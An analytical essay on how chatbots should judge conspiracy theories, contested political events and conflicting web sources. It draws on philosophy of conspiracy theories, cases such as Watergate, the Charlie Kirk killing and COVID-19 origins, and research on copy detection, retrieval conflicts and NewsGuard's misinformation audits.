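The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule took a broadly generalist position in "Conspiracy Theories" (2009). They accepted that some conspiracy theories are true, but argued that believers often have a "crippled epistemology", meaning they know few relevant facts and get them from a narrow circle. They also argued that governments in open societies struggle to keep large secrets for long, because journalists and rivals have strong reasons to expose them.

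The British philosopher Quassim Cassam blamed belief in conspiracy theories on the believers' intellectual character. His example was Oliver, an invented man who is sure that 9/11 was an inside job. Oliver ignores important evidence, trusts unreliable sources and jumps to conclusions. Cassam considered gullibility Oliver's main fault.

Dentith objected that Oliver is fictional, and that a real believer may have better reasons. Historians and scientists select evidence too, because nobody can present all of it, but that doesn't show that conspiracy theorists select it as carefully as historians do.

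Dentith also argued that it matters how common conspiracies are. If they are common, it is reasonable to consider one when explaining an event. But a chatbot reading a web page needs to know how often published conspiracy theories are true. If a secret plot lay behind one in ten assassinations, and ten incompatible conspiracy theories circulated about each killing, at most one theory in a hundred would be true.

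A theory from that group starts with a 1% probability of being true. A page with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise that to only about 9%, while evidence with a ratio of 10,000 would raise it to about 99%. The generalists are right that the class gives a low starting point, but strong evidence can overcome it, as the particularists argue.

Dentith (2018) comes close to accepting this in *Expertise and conspiracy theories*. A theory's resemblance to others that turned out to be false can help set its prior probability, but someone still has to examine the evidence.

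People who hear a conspiracy theory may not have to investigate it themselves. *When to Dismiss Conspiracy Theories Out of Hand* argues that ordinary people may reject a theory because it conflicts with reliable testimony, even if they can't answer the arguments for it. Few people know enough physics to assess whether explosives brought down the Twin Towers, and nobody could investigate every theory. This doesn't apply if they have strong evidence against the testimony. A chatbot has less excuse than a busy person for not checking documents, since it can read a long court filing in seconds, but it can't examine physical evidence such as a bullet.

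In "Of Conspiracy Theories" (1999), Brian Keeley took a position between the two sides. He noticed that conspiracy theories often depend on "errant data", facts that the accepted account leaves unexplained or that contradict it. Every account of a complicated event leaves some facts unexplained, so errant data alone proves little. He also thought that explaining away contrary evidence as part of the cover-up didn't necessarily make a theory bad, since real conspirators do hide and forge evidence.

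Keeley objected that some conspiracy theories need more and more conspirators as time passes. If investigators, courts and newspapers all fail to find the plot, the theory's supporters must count them among the conspirators, until they can hardly trust anyone. Doubt about a theory should therefore grow the longer capable people search for evidence without finding any. A chatbot can apply this test without treating new theories as absurd.

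### Watergate and the Gulf of Tonkin

In June 1972, police caught five men breaking into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate complex in Washington. President Nixon's press secretary dismissed it as "a third-rate burglary attempt". That October, the Washington Post reported that the FBI had connected the break-in to a large campaign of spying and sabotage to help re-elect Nixon. Nixon won the election a month later. It took until August 1974 for a newly released tape to prove his part in the cover-up, and he resigned within days.

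In October 1972, a chatbot that doubted every result about Watergate would have doubted the Washington Post's reporting when it was most useful to voters.

Cassam can reply with the distinction he drew in *Conspiracy Theories* (2019) between theories about conspiracies, such as the accepted account of Watergate, and "Conspiracy Theories" with capital letters, which he described as speculative, amateurish and a form of political propaganda. Journalists, prosecutors and a Senate committee uncovered Watergate by ordinary methods, so their success doesn't vindicate Oliver. A generalist can also point out that people remember Watergate because it was true and have forgotten most of the false accusations of the period.

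This defends generalism well as a view about history, but it helps less when someone must decide before the facts are in. In October 1972, nobody could classify the Watergate story by how it would turn out. Its sourcing set it apart at the time, since named reporters with reputations were describing the findings of an official investigation. A chatbot that judged the story only by its topic would have missed that difference.

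On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese boats attacked an American destroyer in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two days later, the US government reported a second attack, and Congress soon authorised President Johnson to use force in Vietnam. The second attack never happened, and a study by Robert Hanyok, a historian at the US National Security Agency, concluded that intelligence staff had presented intercepted messages selectively to suggest that it had. The agency released the study in 2005.

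The American sailors seem to have believed at first that they were under attack, and the deception came afterwards, so Dentith isn't quite right to call the incident a false flag, an attack that one party stages and blames on another. But the case shows that respectable sources can agree and still be wrong. Newspapers repeated the government's account, and readers had little reason to reject it. The testimony principle would have permitted them to believe it, even though it was false.

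### Political developments and contested political events

Anthropic's instruction to believe surprising "political developments" but doubt "contested political events" gives no clear answer when something is both. The part about doubt begins with "However", which suggests it is an exception that overrides the first part, but that reading would let any government or movement make Claude doubt an event by disputing it loudly enough. Claude would have to doubt that Joe Biden won the 2020 US presidential election because Donald Trump's supporters contested the result, even though officials in every state certified the count.

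It is better to divide the claims than the topics. Claude could trust reports that an event happened and doubt early accounts of who was secretly behind it. For example, it would accept that a coup had taken place but be slow to repeat that a foreign intelligence service had organised it. This goes beyond Anthropic's wording but fits its apparent purpose.

Reports of tanks in a capital city deserve less doubt than claims about who gave secret orders, because thousands of people could see whether the tanks were there and would quickly contradict a false report. Few people know who gave the orders, and those who do have reasons to lie. Confident accusations would probably appear online in the first hours whether or not they were true, so finding one is little evidence that it is true (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

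The division also covers theories that deny an event, such as the claim that the Sandy Hook shooting was staged. A chatbot that trusts the reports of the shooting has already rejected that claim, so it doesn't need a special rule for hoaxes.

The division works well for Watergate if the chatbot also doubts officials. It would have accepted that the break-in happened, but doubted both the first accusations against the White House and the White House's assurance that the break-in was a minor burglary.

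In the Gulf of Tonkin case, the US government reported an attack that had not happened. The attack supposedly took place at sea, at night, and Americans got almost all their information about it from their own government. Trust in reports of an event should therefore depend on how many independent people could have observed it.

### The killing of Charlie Kirk

On 10 September 2025, a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in front of several thousand people at Utah Valley University. The killing was both the unexpected death of a public figure and a political development, and it soon became a contested political event.

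Some chatbots got basic facts about the killing of Charlie Kirk wrong. NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI 'Fact Checks' Spread False Claims* (2025) reports that Perplexity's X account told users a day after the killing that Kirk was still alive. Grok dismissed a video of the shooting as edited or staged satire and described Kirk as "fine and active as ever". CBS News found a dozen posts from the following day in which Grok claimed that Kirk was alive, and others in which it called the FBI's reward offer a hoax. Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'* quotes a reply in which Grok mentioned Kirk's death but still treated it as a satirical "meme".

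Chatbots also accused the wrong people. CBS News found ten posts in which Grok misidentified the suspect. NewsGuard described a case in which Grok named a supposed Utah Democrat as the suspect and cited CNN, the New York Times and Fox News, none of which had reported this. The man was a 77-year-old retired banker who was in Toronto at the time. Google's AI Overview, the summary that sometimes appears above its search results, identified the last person to ask Kirk a question as the person the FBI was looking for.

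Dividing the claims would have helped with both kinds of mistake, because crowds, videos and official statements supported the report of Kirk's death, while the early names came mostly from rumours. It wouldn't have stopped Grok from inventing its citations, since trusting sources the right amount doesn't help a chatbot that misreports them.

A Google summary also included the false claim that Kirk had been on Myrotvorets, a Ukrainian database of supposed enemies, and pro-Kremlin sources cited the summary as evidence. The claim doesn't name a killer, but it gives readers a reason to suspect Ukraine. A chatbot should also be cautious about repeating background details whose main effect is to suggest a culprit.

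These examples don't show how often chatbots failed. NewsGuard and CBS News collected errors rather than testing a sample of answers, and a Google spokesperson told both that the vast majority of Google's responses on the topic were accurate. Perplexity removed its X account and told CBS News that the account lacked improvements made to its other products. It is also unclear which wrong answers followed a search. Neither outlet reported on Claude, so the case tests the proposed division, not Anthropic's instruction.

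Two days after Charlie Kirk was killed, Utah's governor announced that police had Tyler Robinson in custody. A chatbot could report the arrest as fact, but Robinson's guilt was still an accusation. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin on 21 June 2028, according to CBS News' *Charlie Kirk's accused killer set to stand trial for aggravated murder*. A chatbot should describe him as the accused, but it doesn't have to give every other theory equal space before a verdict.

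Some of those theories appeared long after the first hours. Putterman (2026), in *Charlie Kirk's assassination, one year later*, traced how rumours about staging and the gunman's identity gave way to elaborate claims that Israel ordered the killing, that Kirk's own organisation betrayed him, or that an exploding microphone killed him. A rule to doubt only early accounts would not have covered these later theories. Doubt should last until there is evidence that others have been able to test.

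The evidence against the microphone theory has been through some of that testing. Utah's medical examiner recovered a bullet fragment, found no explosive residue, and concluded that Kirk died of a gunshot wound. Investigators recovered a rifle and a spent casing, and a campus police officer testified to hearing gunfire.

Another theory shows what Keeley meant by errant data. An AI-generated online book about the killing had a publication date of 9 September, the day before it happened, and some people took this as proof of a plot. Amazon explained that the date was a technical error and that the book went on sale late on the afternoon of the killing.

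In March 2026, court filings showed that a federal laboratory couldn't conclusively match the bullet fragment to the rifle. Some people concluded from this that Robinson wasn't the gunman, but an inconclusive test isn't a mismatch. Experts told PolitiFact, the fact-checking site that published Putterman's article, that damaged fragments often give this result, and the laboratory did match the spent casing to the rifle. A chatbot that doubted the whole topic might have ignored the ballistics report along with the false conclusion, instead of using the report to explain why the conclusion didn't follow.

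### The origin of COVID-19

The main facts in the Kirk case were clear within hours, but scientists and governments still disagree about how the COVID-19 pandemic began. The virus may have passed naturally from animals to people, perhaps at a market in Wuhan, or it may have escaped from a laboratory in the same city.

Here the division between events and secret culprits could mislead a chatbot into accepting a natural origin by default, because it needs no culprit, and doubting only a laboratory origin. A laboratory accident wouldn't require a plot either, though concealing it would, and governments have concealed accidents before.

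It also helps to separate the claim that the virus escaped by accident from the claim that someone built it as a weapon. US intelligence agencies rejected the weapon theory in 2021 but disagreed about whether there had been an accident. In January 2025, the CIA judged a research-related origin more likely, but with low confidence. That June, an expert group at the World Health Organization concluded that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but the group couldn't rule out a laboratory leak because China hadn't supplied the data it had requested.

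Anthropic's phrase "areas without scientific consensus" describes this question better than "conspiracy theories" does. A chatbot should doubt any page that presents either origin as proved. It can still report which way the evidence leans, who disagrees and what information is missing, which would teach the user much more than just calling the question controversial.

Whether a claim is labelled a conspiracy theory can change over time. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in the medical journal The Lancet condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus that causes COVID-19 didn't have a natural origin. Peter Daszak, who organised the statement, led an organisation that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and The Lancet later published a fuller account of his interests. In May 2021, Facebook stopped removing posts that claimed people had made the virus.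 The same month, PolitiFact withdrew a fact-check that had rejected a similar claim, because scientists now disputed the issue more widely.

This shows that experts, platforms and fact-checkers can call an open question a conspiracy theory, and that some of them may have a personal interest in doing so. None of it establishes that the virus came from a laboratory.

### Who decides, and when the list goes out of date

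Anthropic wrote the list of topics, but Claude decides in each conversation whether a subject falls under one of them. The company gives only a few examples, so Claude relies largely on what it learned in training about which ideas are disreputable.

A list of topics that deserve more doubt can go out of date even if its wording never changes. A model trained on text from 2020 would probably have learned that the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory was a fringe belief. A year later, it would have applied that label to a question that intelligence agencies were investigating. A model's sense of what counts as a conspiracy theory has a cutoff date, just like its knowledge of who runs a company. Before a chatbot doubts search results because of their topic, it should check whether the topic's reputation has changed.

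The extra doubt also tends to favour the older account. If Claude distrusts all the results on a subject, it is left with what it learned in training, which often includes what officials said before anyone had investigated them. Claude would then doubt new evidence of wrongdoing more than the original denial, even if nobody at Anthropic intended this.

Officials can exploit this bias by calling an accusation a conspiracy theory. In the 1930s, the Dewey Commission, an independent inquiry, concluded that Stalin's government had rigged the Moscow trials of its opponents. The Soviet government dismissed the findings as disinformation. Dentith uses the case to distinguish authority from expertise. A government may have political reasons for endorsing an account.

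Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, died from a nerve agent in Malaysia in 2017. North Korea's government blamed a heart attack and called contrary reports a conspiracy against the country. A chatbot shouldn't become more sceptical of a toxicology report because a suspect disputes it.

In *When Claude is Wrong*, the journalist Russ Baker complains that Claude described his news outlet as "conspiracy-adjacent", which he thought would make readers dismiss its work. He is defending his own outlet, and his point that 65% of Americans reject the lone-gunman theory of the Kennedy assassination is not evidence about who shot Kennedy. But his complaint is reasonable, because the label would discredit a well-documented article along with a weak one, and readers couldn't tell from it which claims Claude had checked.

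A chatbot should question people who accuse a government as closely as it questions officials, because accusers can be just as self-interested. It should ask how each side could know, what it would gain from lying, and whether anyone independent has seen its evidence. Those questions would have given a chatbot more reason to believe the Washington Post than the White House in October 1972, and they gave more reason to believe the medical examiner than the people who blamed a microphone in September 2026.

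## What stricter verification requires

Anthropic tells Claude to be "appropriately skeptical" on some topics but doesn't say what Claude should do differently on those topics. When a claim is doubtful, a chatbot can search again in neutral words, trace the claim to its origin, look up the publisher, or look for independent support. If the claim is still doubtful, the chatbot can attribute it to someone instead of asserting it, or decline to draw a conclusion. Each of these steps takes time or makes the answer less useful, so the chatbot also needs some idea of how sure it has to be.

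### How sure a chatbot should be

The verification threshold is the probability a claim must reach before the chatbot states it as fact. It depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, C1 the cost of asserting a falsehood, and C2 the cost of withholding a truth. Asserting the claim is a mistake only if it is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. Withholding it is a mistake only if it is true, so the expected cost is p × C2. The chatbot should assert the claim when

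(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2, or, rearranged, p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, 90% if asserting a falsehood is nine times worse, and 99% if it is 99 times worse. A restaurant's opening hours might belong near the bottom of that range and the name of a murder suspect near the top. A dangerous topic raises C1 and therefore the threshold, whereas unreliable search results only make the threshold harder to reach.

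Withholding a claim is different from denying it. "Maduro has not been captured" is also a claim and has its own threshold. If wrongly asserting the capture and wrongly denying it are each nine times worse than staying silent, a chatbot should assert it when more than 90% confident that it happened, deny it when less than 10% confident, and otherwise leave the question open.

A chatbot can also attribute a claim instead of asserting or withholding it. Suppose asserting a falsehood does 9 units of harm and withholding a truth does 1. Writing "the police chief says" does 2 units of harm if the claim is false, because some users will believe it anyway, and 0.2 if it is true, because some will doubt it. On these invented figures, the chatbot should withhold the claim if it is less than 71% likely to be true, attribute it between 71% and 97%, and assert it above 97%. The option to attribute raises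 the threshold for asserting from 90% to 97%. Above 97%, the claim is so likely to be true that the harm from making users doubt it outweighs the protection attribution offers if it is false.

### Why copies don't corroborate

Suppose a claim has prior odds of 1 to 50, and each independent page that reports it has a likelihood ratio of 5. Three such pages multiply the odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, which gives 125 to 50, or a probability of about 71%. A fourth would raise it to about 93%. But if two of the three pages copied the other without checking it, the odds rise only to 5 to 50, or about 9%, and more copies would leave the probability there. A site that reprints everything it receives would have published the same text whether or not the claim was true, so its copy has a likelihood ratio of 1. An editor who checks a story before reprinting it adds some evidence, though less than a reporter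 who starts from scratch.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested whether language models make this distinction. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so the models could judge the claims only by the reports in the prompt. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims as true.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
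|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical, from different outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

The models could not have known that these claims were false, and they accepted true claims about invented people roughly as often. Their mistake was to become more confident because of copies. Llama and phi4 clearly did this, but the smaller rise in Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence could be chance.

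The note should have brought acceptance back to the level for a single report. It barely changed acceptance by Llama and phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, including the true ones, even though three copies are still as much evidence as one report. All four models are small or more than a year old, so newer ones may do better.

A rule that only counts publications works badly. Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of news in which each lie had one origin and ten copies, and half of the true claims had only one independent source. A program that required three reports before accepting a claim accepted every copied lie and only a quarter of the truths. Requiring two independent sources, with software to detect copies, still let in 57% of the lies and blocked half of the truths. The software missed 8% of copies, and each one it missed was counted as a new source. With ten copies per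 lie, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.92^10, or 57%.

Removing the detected copies and letting a language model judge the remaining reports worked better. Across four models, this reduced acceptance of copied lies by 10 to 24 percentage points and acceptance of truths by at most 4.2 points. It helped Gemini 2.5 Flash least, since that model usually accepted the first report anyway.

Copying is common in news. In a sample of 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019, 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet, and the true share is higher because the sample left out many matching articles. Most copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndication.

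Rewording makes copies harder to detect. The software compared five-word phrases and missed all 600 articles that three language models had rewritten. The researchers then measured what share of the names, numbers and quotations in the later article was missing from the earlier one, and treated a share below 40% as a sign of copying. This test caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model, and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports.

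But the same test caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists add names and figures. The test also can't detect when two sites agree on a lie and write it up separately. A chatbot can therefore rule out a good deal of false corroboration, but it can't be certain that two sources are independent.

### Following a claim and looking up its source

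A chatbot can often improve its evidence by leaving the suspected answer out of the query. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, searched for PayPal's former chief executive by name. A search for "PayPal chief executive" wouldn't have favoured that person. Likewise, after a killing, "what police know about the suspect" is a better query than a rumoured name with the word "killer".

Tracing a claim means following links and credits back to someone who could know, such as a witness, a court or a laboratory. Checking the outlets Grok cited when it accused a retired banker of killing Charlie Kirk would have shown that none had named him. Tracing also shows when several articles share an origin, so that ten articles based on one police statement can be counted as one source. The origin can still be wrong, as the US government was when it reported a second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin.

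The chatbot can also investigate the publisher. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten historians, ten professional fact checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites. Easily faked features, such as an official-looking logo, often misled the historians and students. The fact checkers soon left an unfamiliar site and opened new tabs to see what others said about it, a practice the researchers called lateral reading. They were the fastest and most accurate group, according to Stanford News (2017). Ten fact checkers are too few to give precise rates, and other skills may have helped them.

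One task compared the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, with the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away from it. Their names and websites look equally respectable, so studying the pages closely hardly helps, but a reader can learn the difference from a quick search for the College.

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy specialist, turned these habits into a routine he calls SIFT: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context. A chatbot can follow the same steps. Everything on a page, including its "about us" section, comes from the publisher whose reliability is in question, so the chatbot should search for the publisher's name and read what other people have written about it.

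Researchers have begun to automate source checking. Schlichtkrull, in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (2024), had programs summarise facts that should affect a reader's trust in an outlet, such as its owners, funding and record of errors. The summaries can also cover single topics, since an outlet may be dependable in general but not on health care or on a company that advertises with it. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) describes a public test of systems that help people read laterally. The systems suggest questions to investigate and supply background with citations, rather than judging whether an article is true or false.

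Lateral reading works less well on new sites, because nobody has written about them yet. If a chatbot finds nothing about a site, it has no reason to give the page more weight than any anonymous page, though the lack of coverage doesn't show that the site is dishonest.

### Which sources models favour

Models already favour some sources over others. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two conflicting tables about an invented person or thing and varied the named source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users.

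Repetition reversed this order. When a social media user's table appeared twice and the government's once, all 13 models leaned towards the user's version, though the second copy added no evidence. When a single table was attributed to two users, the models still favoured the government's. Repeating the text therefore influenced them more than adding a second person's name. An instruction to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough. For one small model, extra training and a prompt about credibility together removed almost four fifths of the effect.

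The results depend partly on the task. In the test by Metales and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B accepted none of the false claims when all three copies came from a single outlet. The model had to judge whether a single claim was true or false, whereas Schuster and colleagues had it choose between two versions.

A publisher's reputation also matters when the content is the same. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models pairs of articles or papers that had the same meaning but different publishers' names. Some preferences were sensible. For example, the models chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for papers on health but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision.

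Other preferences were inconsistent. Some models favoured news sources with more followers, and others favoured those with fewer. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when shown its name, but 53% of the time when shown its X account name. A model that relies on familiar names but doesn't recognise the matching accounts may also be easy to fool with an imitation.

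Favouring a publisher with a good record is reasonable, but the preference can outweigh the content. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) found that shopping, hotel and research agents typically picked the worse of two matches 68% of the time when it came from a favoured site and the better one came from a disfavoured site. When the sites were reversed, the agents picked the worse match 2% of the time.

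Models also fail to apply their own judgments about sources. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models a piece of fan fiction that mentioned an invented agency's budget, and told them to answer "I don't know" unless they had a trustworthy source. The models could identify the better sources when asked directly, but with such unreliable documents, every model repeated the false figures more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always.

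The models did much better when an encyclopedia article gave a different figure. They could apparently choose the better of two sources but couldn't reject a bad one when no other source contradicted it. Data voids put a chatbot in this position. The failure may be less common now, because models that reasoned before answering did better and the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

### Matching the answer to the disagreement

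When sources disagree, how a chatbot should answer depends on why they disagree. In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues collected Google results for 458 questions and had trained annotators sort the disagreements by type. The table gives an example of each type and the answer it calls for.

| What the results contain | Example | Suitable answer |
|---|---|---|
| No real conflict | When the Titanic set sail | One direct answer without hedging |
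| Different but compatible answers | Which airport is the biggest | The largest by area and the busiest by passengers |
| Disputed opinions or research | Whether fasting helps people with diabetes | A neutral account of each side |
| Outdated pages | How many countries recognise same-sex marriage | The latest figure |
| A false or inaccurate page | When a television season came out | The correct date, without the wrong one |

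Google's researchers found that models usually included the right answer but often presented it badly. When a question had a correct answer, about 90% of replies to an ordinary prompt included it, but only 59% to 68% of all replies took a suitable form. Some replies presented an old count of space station visitors as a competing opinion, and others presented one side of a real dispute as the whole answer.

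Disputed questions were the hardest. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched on, answered 36% of them suitably, but 73% when it had to identify the kind of conflict first. On questions without a conflict, the same step lowered its score slightly, from 78% to 75%. The best model identified the kind of conflict correctly only 65% of the time. Supplying the correct kind raised the share of suitable answers by 24 percentage points on average.

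Only five of the 458 questions turned up misinformation, and the television example was an ordinary mistake, since the page gave the date the season ended. But Cattan and colleagues took their questions from existing research collections, so their count doesn't show how often users encounter false pages, especially on subjects that attract forgers.

### Methods that decide between memory and sources

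Some researchers build the decision into software instead of leaving it to a prompt. *TrustMargin* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a model answer twice, once from memory and once with 20 retrieved passages. If the answers differ, the program compares them using the probabilities the model assigns to each.

It calculates a prior margin, which is how much more probable the model finds the retrieved answer than the remembered one when it sees only the question. This is usually negative, since the model chose the other answer from memory. The program also measures how much each answer gains in probability when the model sees the question together with the passages, compared with the passages alone. This guards against names that merely appear often in the passages. The difference between the two gains is the binding margin. Then

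trust score = prior margin + 0.5 × binding margin

and the program uses the retrieved answer if the score is above −1.5. The margins are differences in average log probability per token, a token being a word or part of one. With a prior margin of −2 and a binding margin of 1.6, the score is −1.2 and the retrieved answer wins. With a binding margin of 0.4, the score is −1.8 and memory wins.

Xu and colleagues tested this on two sets of questions that take several steps to answer. The largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 37.3 from memory and 36.3 with retrieval, on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answer. TrustMargin raised the score to 42.6, which is about 41% of the gain possible from always choosing the better answer. It chose memory 60% of the time when memory was better, and retrieval 76% of the time when retrieval was better. TrustMargin can't help when both answers are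 wrong.

*Seeing through the Conflict*, by Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), gives the model three signals as extra input: whether a passage is about the same subject as the question, whether the two are factually consistent, and whether the model seems able to answer from memory. The researchers trained one program to group statements by subject and another to separate paraphrases from contradictions. The signals let the model detect when a passage is relevant but conflicts with the facts. On a test of detecting conflicts, the method scored 84.3 out of 100, compared with 71.2 for ordinary prompting and 79.1 for the best earlier method.

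Its effect on answers is less certain. Ye and colleagues say the method cut the rate at which misleading passages overrode correct memories by 29.3 percentage points. But in their results, this rate rises from 19.5% to 61.9% for one Llama model and is labeled as better when lower, so either the label or the claim must be wrong.

Both methods also pose a problem for search because they give more weight to memory when the model is confident, even about facts that may have changed since its training. Ye and colleagues suggest trusting memory whenever the signal for answering from memory is above 0.7. For facts that have changed, this would bring back the outdated answers that web search is meant to correct.

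EvidentialRAG decides among sources instead. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, have a small model read five passages, note the answer each one supports, and score the strength of the evidence. The program merges answers that differ only in wording, such as "NYC" and "New York City". It then divides each passage's weight between the possible answers and ignorance:

belief in an answer = its evidence / (total evidence + number of possible answers)

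ignorance = number of possible answers / (total evidence + number of possible answers)

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a passage gives 8 units of evidence for the first and none for the second. Belief in the first answer is 8/10 = 0.8, and ignorance is 2/10 = 0.2. If another passage supports the second answer just as strongly, the conflict between the passages is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The program adds 60% of this conflict to their shared ignorance, 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, for a total uncertainty of about 0.42. The chatbot therefore explains the disagreement, as it does for any total from 0.35 up to 0.65. Below 0.35 it answers directly, and at 0.65 or above it declines to conclude.

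On questions with unreliable or contradictory passages, this method made unsupported claims in 34.8% of answers, compared with 68.4% for ordinary retrieval and 45.3% for the best rival. It acknowledged the conflict in 51.2% of cases, up from 12.1% with ordinary retrieval, and declined to answer 39.2% of the time. On standard questions it was about as accurate as the best rival. But when Hossain and colleagues raised the cut-offs so that the chatbot declined less often, unsupported claims fell further, to 32.1%. Stricter cut-offs are supposed to prevent such claims, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the cut-offs.

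EvidentialRAG also treats every passage as equally reliable and gives copies full weight. If three copies of one page each give the first answer a belief of 0.8, uncertainty falls to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, and the program answers with high confidence. EvidentialRAG would need to remove copies beforehand, as Metales and colleagues did.

### The cost in time and searches

These methods add little computing time. EvidentialRAG took 2.1 seconds per question, compared with 1.2 for ordinary retrieval, and the method of Ye and colleagues kept 94% of the model's normal speed. TrustMargin produces two answers and scores each in three ways. These figures don't include further searches, because all three methods use passages the system has already found.

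Searching and reading can take much more work. If the chatbot looks for an independent report, opens a page and looks up the publisher for each of five claims in an answer, it needs 15 extra steps, so it has to choose which claims to check. A check can save at most the expected loss from the chatbot's best choice without it. If the penalty is 9 for accepting a false claim and 1 for rejecting a true one, that maximum is 0.02 for a claim with a 2% probability of being true, 0.9 at 90%, and 0.009 at 99.9%. Checking is therefore most valuable for claims near the 90% threshold.

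This calculation is only as accurate as the chatbot's probability estimate. A model that assigned a probability near 100% to Maduro still being in power would not have checked, so a chatbot should search at least once for facts that may have changed, whatever its estimate.

Opening a search result is one of the easiest checks, yet models often skip it. Walters and colleagues gave seven set-ups the same search results, and the set-ups answered without opening any page in 2.6% to 76% of cases. When they relied on snippets alone, 6.4% of the answers with citations misrepresented the cited page, compared with 2.3% when they had opened the page they cited.

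## How often chatbots repeat false claims they find

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers wrote a false passage and gave it to a model. Auditors instead take false claims already circulating online and ask commercial chatbots about them. The share of answers that repeat a falsehood ranges from 5% in one audit to 40% in another, and much of that difference comes from how the auditors chose the claims and worded the questions.

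### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has audited the leading chatbots since July 2024. For each audit, its analysts pick ten false claims from their catalogue, on subjects such as politics, health and international affairs. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* describes the three prompts they give each chatbot for each claim. A neutral prompt asks about the claim, a leading prompt assumes it is true and asks for details, and a "malign" prompt tries to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. An audit of ten chatbots therefore produces 300 responses.

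The analysts then mark each response as a debunk, a non-answer or misinformation. If a chatbot repeats the claim but adds a warning to be careful, they still mark the response as misinformation.

In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the share of chatbot responses that repeated a falsehood rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, non-answers fell from 31% to zero, and debunks, which made up the rest, rose from 51% to 65%. When NewsGuard counted non-answers as failures too, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%.

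Whether the chatbots got better or worse depends on how bad a repeated falsehood is compared with a non-answer. In August 2024, 18 of every 100 responses repeated a falsehood and 31 were non-answers. In August 2025, 35 repeated a falsehood and none were non-answers. The chatbots therefore got worse if a falsehood is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a non-answer.

But this compares only two months, and results for other months vary a lot. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* gives the counts for the first audit, in July 2024. NewsGuard reported a much worse result for December 2024 (NewsGuard, 2025) and a better one for June 2025. The last column of the table excludes non-answers.

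| Month | Repeated the falsehood | No answer | Debunked it | False share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28.5% | 11.5% | 60% | 32% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Of these months, August 2024 was when chatbots repeated false claims least often, so almost any later month would look bad in comparison. The rate had risen by only five points since July 2024, and the last column shows no steady trend. From August 2024 on, though, chatbots declined to answer less and less often, until they stopped declining altogether.

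Ten claims is also a very small sample. If all 300 responses were independent, the margin of error on 35% would be about 5 percentage points either way. But the chatbots search much the same web, so they often fail on the same claim. If every response to a given claim had the same result, NewsGuard would in effect have ten observations, and the margin would be about 30 points. The actual margin is somewhere between the two, and two or three unusually convincing hoaxes in a month could change the average a lot.

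NewsGuard continued the series into 2026 with eleven chatbots, after adding the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. In January, the chatbots repeated "more than 28%" of the false claims, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard's public summary for May 2026 omits the overall rate and individual chatbots' scores.

NewsGuard blames web search for the falsehoods. It says chatbots that used to decline to answer now search a web where propagandists have planted false claims, and treat unreliable sites as credible. This is plausible, but the companies added search and reduced refusals over the same period, and NewsGuard didn't compare the same chatbots with search on and off. Suzgun and colleagues made that comparison using questions about true news, and the chatbots answered 89% to 97% correctly with search and 51% to 61% without it. Search may bring in falsehoods, but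 it also prevents many wrong answers about ordinary news.

### Differences between chatbots

NewsGuard first published scores for named chatbots in September 2025, in its report on that August's audit. The Decoder lists Inflection's Pi as the worst, with falsehoods in 57% of its responses. Perplexity followed with 47%, ChatGPT and Meta AI with 40% each, and Microsoft's Copilot and Mistral's Le Chat with 37% each. Gemini had 17% and Claude 10%.

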